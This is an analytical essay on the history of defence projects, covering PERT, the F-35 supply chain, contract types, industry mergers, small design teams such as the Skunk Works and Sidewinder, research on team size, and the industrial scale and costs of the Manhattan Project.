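A planner who uses PERT lists every task and draws a network that shows which tasks must end before others can begin. For each task, the people doing it give an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. The planner combines them into an expected time, (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. A task that might take 4, 6 or 14 weeks has an expected time of 7 weeks, which is longer than the most likely time because the pessimistic estimate is further from it than the optimistic one. The longest chain of tasks through the network sets the finishing date, so managers know which delays would postpone the whole project. The results are only as good as the estimates, and nobody can estimate well how long an untried technology will take.

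PERT became famous as the reason Polaris succeeded. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, in *The Polaris System Development*, concluded that PERT served as much to protect the programme from outside interference as to manage it. In a separate chapter on project planning, he argued that PERT had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success, but that the myth of its power was very valuable to the Special Projects Office, which cultivated it. Auditors and budget officials who believed that the office had a scientific system of control were more willing to leave it alone.

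Other scholars have largely taken his side. Laufer and Jeffrey (2014) cite Davies and Hobday, who wrote that the office did not really use PERT to build Polaris and showed it mainly to visitors. Davies and Hobday instead credit leadership, good management and shared commitment. These are harder to verify than the use of a chart, and people tend to find them in any project that turned out well. Forty years after the book appeared, Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, used it as an example of how much a thorough case study can reveal about how projects are really run.

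Schriever's staff similarly posted the master schedules on the walls of a guarded control room, where managers could check progress. The room also served to impress visitors. In both programmes, political protection preserved funding and priority for years while the engineers dealt with failures. A newcomer would need similar protection, either from a patron in government or from an investor willing to keep funding the work after several explosions.

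### The F-35 and its suppliers

Lockheed Martin is the prime contractor for the F-35 fighter and assembles most of the aircraft in Fort Worth, Texas. About 1,650 manufacturers have worked on the programme since it began, according to *Global Production of the Israeli F-35I Joint Strike Fighter* (Gallagher, 2025). Gallagher, who works for the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, wanted to know which countries supply parts for Israel's F-35s. He used US government records to count the companies that held subcontracts under six large contracts for production batches from which Israel has bought or expects to buy aircraft.

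The records listed more than 36,000 subcontracts, worth over $41.5 billion, with 609 manufacturers in at least 14 countries. Companies in the United States held 68.2 per cent by value, those in the United Kingdom 16.2 per cent and those in Italy 8.3 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent, approximately, went to the Netherlands, Israel, Canada, Norway, Denmark, Japan, Australia, Türkiye, Luxembourg, Belgium and Germany. If every manufacturer had to deal with every other, there would be 185,136 pairs of companies to coordinate. Because each holds a subcontract under Lockheed Martin, 609 links between Lockheed Martin and the manufacturers are enough in principle.

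The records cover only the first tier, so when one of the 609 buys parts from someone else, the purchase does not appear. Governments inside the programme face gaps similar to those Gallagher faced from outside. Some told critics that they could not trace which of their country's parts went into aircraft for Israel.

The prime contractor's knowledge of its supply chain is limited too. In 2022 the US Department of Defense stopped accepting new F-35s after it learned that a magnet in each aircraft contained an alloy made in China. The alloy had passed from its maker to a magnet supplier, then to a lubrication pump maker, then to Honeywell, which used the pump in a device that helps to start the engine, and finally to Lockheed Martin. POGO's *Use of Chinese Material in F-35 Highlights Pentagon’s Complexity Problem* reports that the pump supplier told Honeywell about the alloy. The government's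 contract inspection agency, which has more than 11,000 people, had not noticed it. Officials said the alloy posed no danger to the aircraft, so the greater worry is that problems with other parts may also go unnoticed.

William LaPlante, then in charge of weapons buying, said a chief executive had told him he thought his company had 300 suppliers, but after counting them found it probably had 3,000. LaPlante did not name the company, so we can't infer much about Lockheed Martin in particular, but such an undercount is plausible for any firm that deals only with its first tier of suppliers.

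Complexity only partly explains the long supplier list. POGO, a US watchdog group, argues that contractors also spread subcontracts widely to win political support, and only companies from partner countries and some customer countries may make F-35 parts. A small team without such obligations could choose fewer suppliers and know them better. But if it bought a ready-made pump, it would still depend on the pump's maker and all of that maker's suppliers.

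### Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts

A specification also determines who pays when the work goes wrong. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs plus a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the company delivers for an agreed sum whatever the work costs. The table compares the two for a hypothetical job with an estimated cost of $100 million and an expected profit of $8 million.

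| Actual cost | Cost-plus with a fixed fee | Fixed price of $108 million |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Government pays $88 million, company earns $8 million | Government pays $108 million, company earns $28 million |
| $100 million | Government pays $108 million, company earns $8 million | Government pays $108 million, company earns $8 million |
| $130 million | Government pays $138 million, company earns $8 million | Government pays $108 million, company loses $22 million |

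A company with a cost-plus contract can attempt something unproven and admit to problems early, since neither will ruin it. But it has little reason to save money, and it needs accounts that will satisfy government auditors, which a young firm may not have. A fixed-price contract gives a company a reason to save money, but one that has bid too low may be tempted to cut back on testing, or to recover its losses by charging heavily for every change the government later requests.

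Some founders and investors in newer defence firms want more fixed-price contracts, arguing that the firms would innovate faster and that their investors, rather than taxpayers, would carry the risk. Mullins (2026), who advised the Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2023 to 2025, disagrees in her *Foreign Affairs* essay, *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security*. She argues that when the government used fixed prices for uncertain work in the past, costs rose, schedules slipped, and the government was left with the risk anyway. She also thinks investors would eventually steer the firms towards products that they can also sell to civilian customers.

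Mullins's essay gives no example of a failed fixed-price programme, but AMRAAM partly fits her argument. Hughes delivered the missile late and had to cover its own overruns, which spared the Air Force that expense. A fixed price probably suits a small team best when most of the technology already works and the team can cover the cost of its own mistakes.

### The mergers after 1993

In the summer of 1993, Secretary of Defense Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the large defence companies to dinner. They told them that the Cold War was over and that the budget could not support them all. The head of Martin Marietta called the dinner the "Last Supper". His company merged with Lockheed in 1995, and Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Raytheon took over Hughes's defence business the same year, which left the Air Force with a single producer of AMRAAM. TRW,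 the company that grew out of Ramo-Wooldridge, became part of Northrop Grumman in 2002.

Several people in newer firms blame these events for slow innovation. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, attributes "the decoupling of commercial innovation from defense" to the dinner. On this view, a few large, protected contractors with little competition had no reason to hurry, and the rules that developed around them kept commercial technology out.

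Mullins replies that the industry was already shrinking. She cites a 1989 study by a Washington research institute, which found that the number of suppliers in the parts of the industry it examined fell by 67 per cent between 1982 and 1987. The four largest firms already had 99 per cent of the submarine business and 97 per cent of the market for space boosters. Chrysler, Ford and IBM had largely left defence by 1990. She adds that Congress loosened the rules in 1994 and 1996, as critics now want it to do again, while the government halved its staff of weapons buyers between 1989 and 1999, leaving fewer people to manage more complicated contracts.

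Her evidence shows that the dinner did not start the decline, but it doesn't show that the later mergers were harmless. The 67 per cent fall is also surprisingly steep, given that defence spending was mostly rising in those years, and may partly reflect how the study counted suppliers. The critics' case is also inconclusive, because the government was cutting its budget when the companies merged, so fewer new weapons would have appeared in the 1990s even if every company had stayed independent. To separate the effects of mergers from those of budget cuts, researchers would need to compare types of weapon where companies merged with types where they did not, under similar budgets.

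The newer firms have begun to merge as well. By Mullins's count, the weapons maker Anduril has bought nine companies since its founding in 2017, and AeroVironment, which makes small drones, has bought six since 2019. Their leaders say they need the acquisitions to broaden what they can offer. The older companies gave much the same reason, and it may be true in both cases. A firm that wants to deliver a whole weapon needs skills its first team did not have, and buying a company that has those skills can be quicker than training its own staff.

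### What the large contractor adds

The thousands of engineers at a large contractor work in small groups. A group of ten may design a valve or write one part of the guidance software, and it can be as quick and talented as any group in a new company. The contractor adds test sites, suppliers whose parts the government has already certified, and people who make sure the groups' work fits together. It also has a record of past mistakes, which is useful only if engineers consult it.

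A newcomer can buy certified parts from existing suppliers, although it may have to wait behind larger customers. It can also borrow government test ranges, but it then has to fit in with the government's schedule. The contractors on the Atlas missile similarly relied on plants and test stands that taxpayers had mostly paid for. A third option is to do without some of these resources by running smaller tests. In the 1950s Lockheed built a cheap six-ton rocket to test nose cones, which saved the Air Force from using up full-size missiles. Those flights tested only the nose cones, so the Air Force still had to fly the complete missile to find out whether everything worked together.

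## When small design teams were faster

A large contractor can also set a few of its own people apart and let them use its workshops, money and reputation without most of its procedures. Lockheed did this in 1943, and the group, later called the Skunk Works, built a jet fighter and then the U-2 spy plane, each within months. Admirers of small teams often cite three more cases. A Navy laboratory developed the Sidewinder missile, the engineer Abraham Karem started in his garage on the drones that led to the Predator, and six people in the Pentagon began Project Maven, which uses AI to search drone video. Each team had, or eventually needed, a much larger organisation behind it.

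### A jet fighter in 143 days

In June 1943 the US Army asked Lockheed for a fighter to counter Germany's new jets. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, a Lockheed engineer, moved 23 engineers and 105 production workers into a guarded shop and a circus tent in Burbank, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TOP SECRET*. Some retellings describe all 128 as engineers, but about four in five were production workers.

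The team started on 26 June and finished the prototype, the XP-80, 143 days later. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* implies that the deadline was 150 days, while the Los Angeles Times reported that Johnson had promised the aircraft in 180. The formal contract arrived on 16 October, day 112, so a company that waited for it before starting would have had a month to finish by the same date. Smithsonian Magazine's *Shooting Star* describes the team working in a draughty building on a merciless schedule, with up to half of them out sick at any one time during flu season.

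The 143 days exclude Lockheed's earlier studies of jet aircraft, which began in 1939, and the development of the engine, which came from Britain. A British engineer warned that the skin of the air intakes was too thin, but the Americans ignored him. When they first ran the engine at full power, the intakes collapsed and wrecked the engine. The only replacement was one that the British maker, de Havilland, had meant for its own prototype fighter. The XP-80 did not fly until 8 January 1944, 196 days after the team started.

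Getting the fighter into service took much longer. The Army wanted a bigger American engine, so Lockheed built a second type of prototype that was 25 per cent heavier. The company had delivered 83 production aircraft by the end of July 1945. Crashes killed Lockheed's chief test pilot and, that August, the country's highest-scoring fighter pilot. Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history* notes that no P-80 reached combat before the war ended, though it later fought extensively in Korea. Lockheed eventually built 1,715.

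*Skunk Works* (Milgrom, 2016) suggests that the urgency may have been exaggerated, but that such an operation could perhaps have come about only through the German threat and Johnson's unusual character. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter had made only test flights when Allied intelligence discovered it in the spring of 1943. Even so, a US comparison after the war rated it above the P-80 in speed and acceleration. Johnson's team built a prototype quickly, but it did not give the United States a lead in jet fighters.

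### The U-2 and its borrowed parts

In 1954 the Air Force rejected Johnson's proposal for a spy plane that resembled a glider with a jet engine, preferring Bell Aircraft's X-16. Air Force engineers argued that the X-16's two engines, wheels and armoured cockpit suited it to several kinds of mission. A group of scientists advising President Eisenhower wanted a plane only for photographing the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet. They persuaded him to give the project to the CIA, with the Air Force assisting. Johnson promised a first flight within eight months of starting construction, while Bell did not expect to finish a prototype before the spring of 1956, according to a once-secret history by the CIA (1992).

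Johnson gathered 25 engineers in the week after Thanksgiving and put them on a 45-hour week. The staff grew to 81 and the week to 65 hours, according to the CIA's *Developing the U-2*. Air & Space Magazine's *That New Black Magic* gives about 50 engineers, perhaps because its figure is from a later date. The longer week gave Johnson 44 per cent more hours from each person, regardless of the team's size. Lockheed shipped the first aircraft on 25 July 1955, and it made its first planned flight on 4 August. The Air Force then cancelled the X-16, which it had kept going in case Johnson failed. A U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, 19 months after Eisenhower's approval, compared with the 20 months allowed in the scientists' plan.

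Lockheed also delivered below the agreed price. The CIA had budgeted $22.5 million for the airframes but paid $18,977,597 for 20 aircraft, including a profit of almost $2 million. The CIA history attributes the low price to Lockheed's use of tools from its F-104 fighter to make everything except the wings and tail, which were new. Chris Pocock, a British historian of the U-2, doubts this because a change of engine had already altered the shape of the rear fuselage, as he notes in comments published by Richelson (2013) in *The Secret History of the U-2*. The existing tools probably saved money, though less than the official history implies.

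The price did not cover the engines, which the Air Force diverted from its bombers and fighters. The engine Johnson wanted wasn't available in quantity until the spring of 1956, and until then the U-2 flew with a heavier, weaker version that tended to cut out at high altitude. Other companies made the cameras and the pilots' pressure suits. Shell developed a fuel that would not boil away in thin air, and making it used so much of the ingredients for Shell's fly spray that the spray ran short across the country. The CIA's 1955 staffing plan for operating the aircraft had 357 posts, including 109 for the Air Force and 156 for contractors' employees. The 81 people at the Skunk Works were responsible for the aircraft, but it needed the work of many others to take useful photographs.

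Johnson saved weight and time by accepting a fragile aircraft. It could withstand manoeuvres of only 2.5 times the force of gravity, a limit used for transports, and the early models had no ejection seat. These limits were acceptable for one pilot flying straight and level above the reach of Soviet interceptors, though they would have made a fighter useless.

### How Johnson's rules saved time

Johnson had 14 rules for running the Skunk Works. They began with the XP-80 and became formal in the early 1950s, according to FoAM's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")*, a copy of Lockheed's own list. The third is to restrict the number of people on a project "in an almost vicious manner" and use 10 to 25 per cent of the normal staff. With a smaller staff, fewer people have to keep each other informed, and it is harder to pass a problem to someone else. The last rule supports the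 third by separating managers' pay from the number of people they supervise, since a manager who earns more for running a bigger department will find reasons to enlarge it.

The rules also apply to the customer, who must keep a small project office and work with the contractor every day. On the U-2 the customer was Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the CIA, reported to its director and was to have a headquarters of only 25 people. The Air Force usually set more rigid specifications, but the CIA told Lockheed what the aircraft had to do and left the details to Johnson, who agreed that this would save a lot of money.

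Engineers could settle questions between companies just as directly. James Baker, a Harvard astronomer who designed the camera lenses, flew to California in January 1955 to ask for six more inches of space. Johnson refused, saying "I'd sell my grandmother for six more inches!", and Baker went home to design a smaller lens. On a large programme the same request might have gone to a change board. The camera proved too sensitive to vibration when engineers flew it in 1957, but another of Baker's designs worked well, so the project lost little.

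Johnson also wanted little paperwork and prompt payment. His eleventh rule, which *Skunk Works* (Sadki, 2015) reproduces from the memoir of his successor, Ben Rich, requires timely funding so that the contractor does not have to keep "running to the bank". In February 1955, nine days before the two sides signed the formal contract, Bissell posted a cheque for $1.25 million to Johnson's home. The money came from a secret reserve that only the CIA's director could spend without vouchers. This let the CIA skip competitive bidding, and Lockheed could buy supplies without a public competition for each purchase. Few projects will get such freedom, because it removes most of the checks on how officials spend public money.

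Seating his engineers within 50 feet of the assembly line may have been Johnson's simplest and most useful practice. When a part did not fit, they gathered the mechanics around a drafting table, agreed on a change and pencilled it onto the drawing. They usually fixed a fault in hours rather than days or weeks. As an invented example, suppose that an eight-month project, with about 170 working days, has 40 faults that each stop work until somebody changes a drawing. Cutting the time per change from two working days to two hours would reduce the total delay from 80 working days to 80 hours, or ten working days.

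The risk of pencilled changes is that the hardware stops matching its drawings, as happened with the Air Force's Atlas missiles. This mattered less for the U-2 because there were only 20 aircraft at first, and the plan assigned five Lockheed employees to support each one. An army mechanic repairing one of several thousand missiles cannot ask the person who drew it and has to rely on the drawings.

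Other companies found the system hard to copy. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*, an essay on Johnson's methods, quotes his complaint that "very seldom has the formula been followed". One reason is probably that a contractor can adopt only half of it without the customer's cooperation. If the customer still sends 100 inspectors and asks for weekly reports, the contractor needs staff to deal with them.

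### Sidewinder against Falcon

The Sidewinder missile came from a government laboratory, the Naval Ordnance Test Station at China Lake, California. In the late 1940s, the physicist William McLean and a few colleagues there began to design a missile that would steer towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. The Navy had not asked for one. The team paid for the early work from the station's discretionary funds, according to *Sidewinder*, Westrum's (1999) history of the project. The Navy began funding the project officially in 1951.

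Their larger rival, Hughes Aircraft, was developing the Falcon missile for the Air Force. Falcon had to help interceptors stop Soviet bombers in any weather, and it worked as part of a complicated radar and fire-control system. McLean chose an easier task. The first Sidewinder was for clear weather and had to approach its target from behind. The team used a rocket tube of a size the Navy already had, and designed the missile to need little from the aircraft carrying it. China Lake also had its own workshops, a test range and Navy pilots to fly the tests, all of which a new company would have had to find.

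The Sidewinder first hit a target drone in September 1953. Two years later the Air Force tested it against Hughes's missile at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. China Lake's crew brought far less test equipment than Hughes's crew. The Air Force later bought the Sidewinder too. By 1962, the radio maker Philco and General Electric had built about 80,000 of the first mass-produced version.

Work on McLean's Sidewinder and Hughes's Falcon began in the 1940s, and both missiles entered service in 1956, so the small team was not simply faster. Its missile was simpler and cheaper, and proved easier to adapt to new aircraft. In Vietnam the Air Force tried a later Falcon on its F-4 fighters, scored only five victories with it, and went back to the Sidewinder. The early Sidewinder also did poorly there, and fewer than one in five of those fired brought down an aircraft. But its simple design left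 room for decades of improvement, and its descendants are still in production.

### Karem's drones against Aquila

In the 1970s the US Army wanted a small drone, Aquila, to find targets for its artillery. Lockheed was the prime contractor, but its missile division did the work, not the Skunk Works. In a 1997 review of drone programmes, GAO reported that the Army originally planned to spend $123 million on 43 months of development and $440 million on 780 aircraft. By the time the Army gave up in 1987, it had spent over $1 billion and expected to pay another $1.1 billion for only 376 aircraft. The planned price of each aircraft and its equipment had risen from about $0.6 million to $2.9 million, not adjusted for inflation. In operational tests, Aquila met its mission requirements on 7 of 105 flights.

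The Army kept adding requirements. Engineers had to fit a laser for guiding shells, night sensors and a jam-resistant radio link into an airframe that was meant to stay small. Each addition was useful to someone, but together they made the drone heavier, more expensive and less reliable. Johnson had avoided this problem on the U-2 because his customer had only one requirement.

Abraham Karem, an aeronautical engineer who had worked on drones in Israel, thought the main problem with drones was that they crashed too often and landed too soon. In the early 1980s he started a company, Leading Systems, in his garage near Los Angeles. With two helpers he built a light drone that could stay in the air for many hours. The drone won over DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (Whittle, *Predator*, 2014). DARPA gave Karem about $40 million from 1984 to develop a larger model called Amber, which flew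 in 1986 and later stayed up for more than a day.

Amber worked, but Karem's company, Leading Systems, failed in the "valley of death" between a working prototype and a production contract. In 1987 Congress, frustrated with Aquila and other programmes, put the services' drone projects under a single office. No service placed a production order for Amber, and by 1990 Leading Systems was bankrupt. Hughes acquired the company's assets and sold them to General Atomics, a privately owned firm with enough money to wait for orders. General Atomics also hired Karem and several of his engineers.

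In January 1994 the Pentagon gave General Atomics a contract for the Predator, a larger drone based on Karem's designs. It flew that July and was over Bosnia a year later, 18 months after the contract but nearly 15 years after Karem started work in his garage. It was still unfinished by the usual standards, and in 2001 the Pentagon's testing office judged it neither effective nor suitable for operations. Shortly afterwards it became one of the most used American aircraft in Afghanistan. Commanders preferred an imperfect drone over the battlefield to a better one still in testing. General Atomics eventually delivered more than 260.

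### The start of Project Maven

By 2017, American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. On 26 April that year, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed a memorandum creating a team to apply machine learning to the problem. The team became known as Project Maven and began with six people inside the Pentagon. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan was responsible for it, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran it day to day.

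Work's memorandum set a narrow first task, which was to build software that could pick out objects, such as vehicles and people, in video from certain drones used against the Islamic State group. Work told the team to proceed in steps of 90 days, and analysts began to use the first version in December 2017, about eight months after he signed the memorandum. The software was not a weapon, so the team did not have to prove that an explosive or an aircraft was safe. The team could also correct the software after delivery, and it retrained early versions on video from the places where analysts were using them.

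The six people bought the software from companies, including Google, that had already developed image recognition for civilian customers. Other workers labelled thousands of video frames to train it. The drones, cameras and communication links already existed. Google said its share was worth about $9 million. After thousands of its employees objected to military work, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract.

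Maven survived because the Pentagon could hire other suppliers. Palantir became the most important of them, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million to supply a system based on Maven. It is hard to judge how fast the early team's eight months were because, unlike McLean and Karem, the team had no single large rival. The closest comparison is with the Pentagon's usual procedures, under which the same officials might have spent those months writing a requirement.

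### What the teams had in common

| Project | People at the start | Who paid | Time taken | Larger rival | Who built or supplied it at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-80 | 23 engineers and 105 production workers | US Army | 143 days to a prototype | German jet programmes | Lockheed |
| U-2 | 25 engineers | CIA and Air Force | 8 months to first flight, 19 to the first Soviet overflight | Bell X-16 | Lockheed |
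| Sidewinder | McLean and a few colleagues | US Navy | About nine years to service | Hughes Falcon | Philco and General Electric |
| Karem's drones | Three | Karem, then DARPA | Nearly 15 years to service as the Predator | Army's Aquila | General Atomics |
| Project Maven | Six | Department of Defense | 8 months to first use | None directly comparable | Palantir and other companies |

The quickest projects relied most on work that others had already done. The P-80 and the U-2 used engines from other programmes, and Maven used commercial software and drones that were already flying. McLean and Karem had to develop more of the technology themselves and then find a buyer. They took roughly as long as the large programmes in GAO's assessments, which average about 11 years. If this pattern holds generally, small teams are fast mostly because they combine things that already work, and they will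 slow down when they need something that nobody has made.

A narrow requirement helped in every case, but someone had to be willing to keep it narrow. McLean could keep it narrow because he had set the task himself. Johnson relied on a president who wanted the U-2 handled outside the Pentagon's bureaucracy. Lockheed's customer for Aquila was the Army, whose many branches each wanted different things, and a small team with the same customer might have done no better.

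The sponsor mattered as much after the prototype was built as before. Lockheed could put the P-80 into its own factories, and the Navy could hire Philco for production. Karem had only DARPA, a research agency that pays for experiments rather than fleets. Investors now provide part of this support for firms such as Anduril, but the firms still need a government to buy the product.

### Research on team size

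Four or five stories are too few to show that small teams are generally more inventive. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019) uses a much larger sample of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. It measures whether each one drew later authors away from earlier work or built on that work.

Their measure uses citations. Take one paper and look at the later papers that cite it or any of the sources in its reference list. Let *a* be the number that cite the paper but none of its sources, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the sources. The disruption score is

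*D* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*).

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources, the score is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. Most of these later papers cite the new paper without its sources, which suggests that it opened a new line of work. If the numbers are 10, 60 and 30, the score is −0.5, and the paper seems to develop earlier work. A 1987 physics paper by three authors that introduced a new theory scored 0.86. A 1995 paper on a celebrated experiment, which confirmed a prediction made by Bose and Einstein in the 1920s, scored −0.58. Both papers were important, so a low score does not mean the work was poor.

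Wu and his colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Between teams of one and teams of 50, the typical work's disruption ranking dropped by about 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, and their successes took longer to attract notice. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same person's work in small and large teams, so it does not seem to come only from different kinds of people choosing different teams.

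In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) showed that scores on this measure fall when reference lists grow longer. A paper with 60 references gives later authors more chances to cite one of its sources than a paper with 20, even if the two are equally original. After adjusting for this and other factors, they found that the link between team size and disruption was very small. Among teams of eight or more it reversed, with larger teams scoring slightly higher. Small groups may still be better at starting new lines of work, but this result makes the original figures a weak basis for predicting what any one team will do.

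Neither study measured speed, and secret weapons work rarely appears in journals. The XP-80 and the U-2 also fit the theory badly, because Johnson succeeded by combining known parts quickly. Of the cases here, the Sidewinder is perhaps closest to what Wu and his colleagues mean by disruption. A few people took up an idea their sponsor had not asked for, and it changed how others designed missiles.

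### The small teams that failed

People tell these stories because the teams succeeded. Most failed small teams leave few records, particularly if they worked in secret or ran out of money before they had a product. Large failures are better documented because auditors examine expensive programmes. GAO, for example, could count how many of Aquila's 105 flights went well. The comparison is therefore unfair, because it sets the best small teams against a fuller range of large ones.

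The effect can be big. Suppose 200 small teams try to build a new weapon and ten succeed. If historians write about all ten successes but only ten of the 190 failures, a reader will find ten successes in 20 cases and conclude that half of small teams succeed, when the true rate is 5 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers for weapons, so the cases above show that a small team can win, but not how often.

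Some failures did leave records, and the most instructive is the P-59, the jet that the P-80 replaced. In 1941 the US Army asked Bell Aircraft to build it as the country's first jet fighter. Bell put a small group of engineers to work in secret, away from its main factory in Buffalo, New York. Like Johnson two years later, they had an urgent sponsor and an engine based on a British design. The P-59 first flew in October 1942, about a year after the order, but it was hardly better than the best propeller fighters, and the Army never used it in combat. Secrecy, a small team and a borrowed engine were not enough to produce a good fighter at Bell, so they cannot by themselves explain the P-80's success.

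Johnson had failures too. In the 1960s the Skunk Works, by then a much larger organisation, built the D-21, an unmanned spy plane meant to photograph a Chinese nuclear test site. The fourth launch from the back of another Lockheed aircraft ended in a fatal collision. Lockheed adapted the drone for launch from a bomber, and the United States sent it over China four times without recovering a usable camera package. Lockheed could absorb such a loss, but a company like Karem's might not have survived its first failure.

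A fair estimate of the odds would need a list of small teams made before anyone knew their results. Researchers could take every small company that won an early weapons research contract in a given year, follow them for 15 years, and count how many put something into service. They would have to do the same for large contractors working on tasks of similar difficulty, because a team that chooses an easy task will usually look fast.

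## Designing a bomb and making one: knowledge, materials and skill

Johnson, McLean and Karem could buy or borrow many of the parts for their aircraft and missiles. In 1942 nobody could buy the material for a nuclear weapon, so the United States had to build an industry to make it as well as design a bomb. It did the two jobs largely at different sites and kept separate accounts for them. Those accounts are an unusually clear record of how much of a new weapon a brilliant design team can produce by itself.

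### Half a million people

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, officially began in August 1942. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took charge that September. The project had cost about $2 billion by 1945, or over $30 billion in 2023 prices, according to the National Park Service.

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites a once-secret personnel report that put peak employment at 125,310. Because people kept leaving, the project had to hire far more than that. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, estimates that about 485,000 people worked on it before the war ended, though the figure is rough because he assumed that 17 per cent left each month. Turnover was highest among construction workers. At Hanford in Washington state, 20 per cent of them left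 each month, which implies an average stay of about five months. The people who ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, left at 6.6 per cent a month, so they stayed about 15 months on average, long enough to become good at the job.

Most of these people worked for private companies. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. At Oak Ridge, the Kellex Corporation designed the largest uranium plant, J.A. Jones Construction built it, and Union Carbide ran it. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak, ran the second largest. Three more contracts went to DuPont, E.B. Badger and Sons, and a Canadian mining company for back-up plants whose product the project hardly used during the war.

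The University of California ran the design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. By 1945 the town had about 6,000 inhabitants and Oak Ridge had 75,000, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*.

### The design laboratory's share of the money

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides the spending up to the end of 1945 by site, using figures from the official history.

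| Where the money went | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 62.9% |
| Hanford | 390 | 20.6% |
| Raw and special materials | 103 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 3.9% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |
| Back-up plants | 27 | 1.4% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Some accounts put the cost of Los Alamos at about $58 million, which would make its share of the project's total about 3 per cent. On either figure, the total would have fallen by less than 4 per cent if Los Alamos had cost nothing. The project spent $111 million in August 1944 alone, more than Los Alamos cost in the whole war.

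In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He thinks Germany never came close to a bomb mainly because it never began an industrial programme, though its scientists were also behind on some points and wrong on others. Oppenheimer took a similar view of his own laboratory's part, telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

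Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's money went on plant and other start-up costs, and the rest on operations. This makes the average cost per bomb misleading. Brookings puts it at $5 billion in 1996 dollars, dividing the spending up to August 1945 by the four bombs and test devices made by then. But the plants kept producing after the war, so the United States could make its fifth bomb for much less than a newcomer would have to pay for its first.

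The 4 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much the designers mattered. In 1944 Los Alamos found that its plan for a plutonium bomb would not work, and had to reorganise around another. If that had failed too, Hanford would have spent $390 million on a material that nobody could use. The accounts also don't separate design from production as neatly as the table suggests. About half of the Los Alamos money went on plant, and engineers at the production sites had to invent much of what they built. The government also paid for several production methods at once because nobody knew which would succeed, and a country that started later could spend less by choosing one. Finally, the total leaves out the $76 million, in 1996 dollars, that the Army Air Forces spent on modifying 46 bombers and training their crews.

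Even the design work was far larger than the physicists had expected. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. MacKenzie attributes most of this growth to practical jobs that had looked simple beforehand. The laboratory even hired an entomologist, because biologists were used to handling tiny samples. It began as something like a university physics department and became an organisation in which most newcomers had one narrow task.

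### Three physicists and a paper design

Oppenheimer's guess of six theorists may have been reasonable for the theory alone. In May 1964, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, the Livermore laboratory in California secretly began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how hard it would be for another country to design one. The experiment tested whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified information, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

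Livermore hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics. Pipkorn left the next year, and Robert Selden, an army reserve captain with a similar education, replaced him. The laboratory gave them basic computing and technical support but no access to its secrets. The work took three person-years over about two and a half years, so on average it occupied little more than one person full time. The technical staff of Los Alamos did that much work in about two hours at its wartime peak.

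When the experiment ended in April 1967, Livermore's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible. One experienced designer told Dobson and Selden that their weapon was comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. The government released the summary report in 2003 with large parts blacked out, so outsiders cannot check how the experts reached their verdict.

The experiment is good evidence that a bomb's design was no longer a serious barrier by the 1960s. Dobson and Selden had one great advantage over Oppenheimer's team because they knew that a bomb could work. But they did not have to obtain any material, find machinists, set up a factory or test the result. Experts judged from their own experience that the paper design would probably work, which is a weaker test than an explosion. Livermore's own professionals had access to the secret files of Los Alamos, yet their first two nuclear tests,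 in 1953, failed.

The experiment is also weak evidence of how an isolated group would do. The two men were American-trained physicists on a laboratory's payroll, and they didn't need to hide or support themselves with other work. Two people are too few to show how often such a team would succeed.

### Skill that is hard to write down

Most of what the paper design lacked was tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, said that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis gives a scientific example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal. In the 1930s, physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but laboratories elsewhere often failed to build one until they hired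 somebody who had worked at Berkeley.

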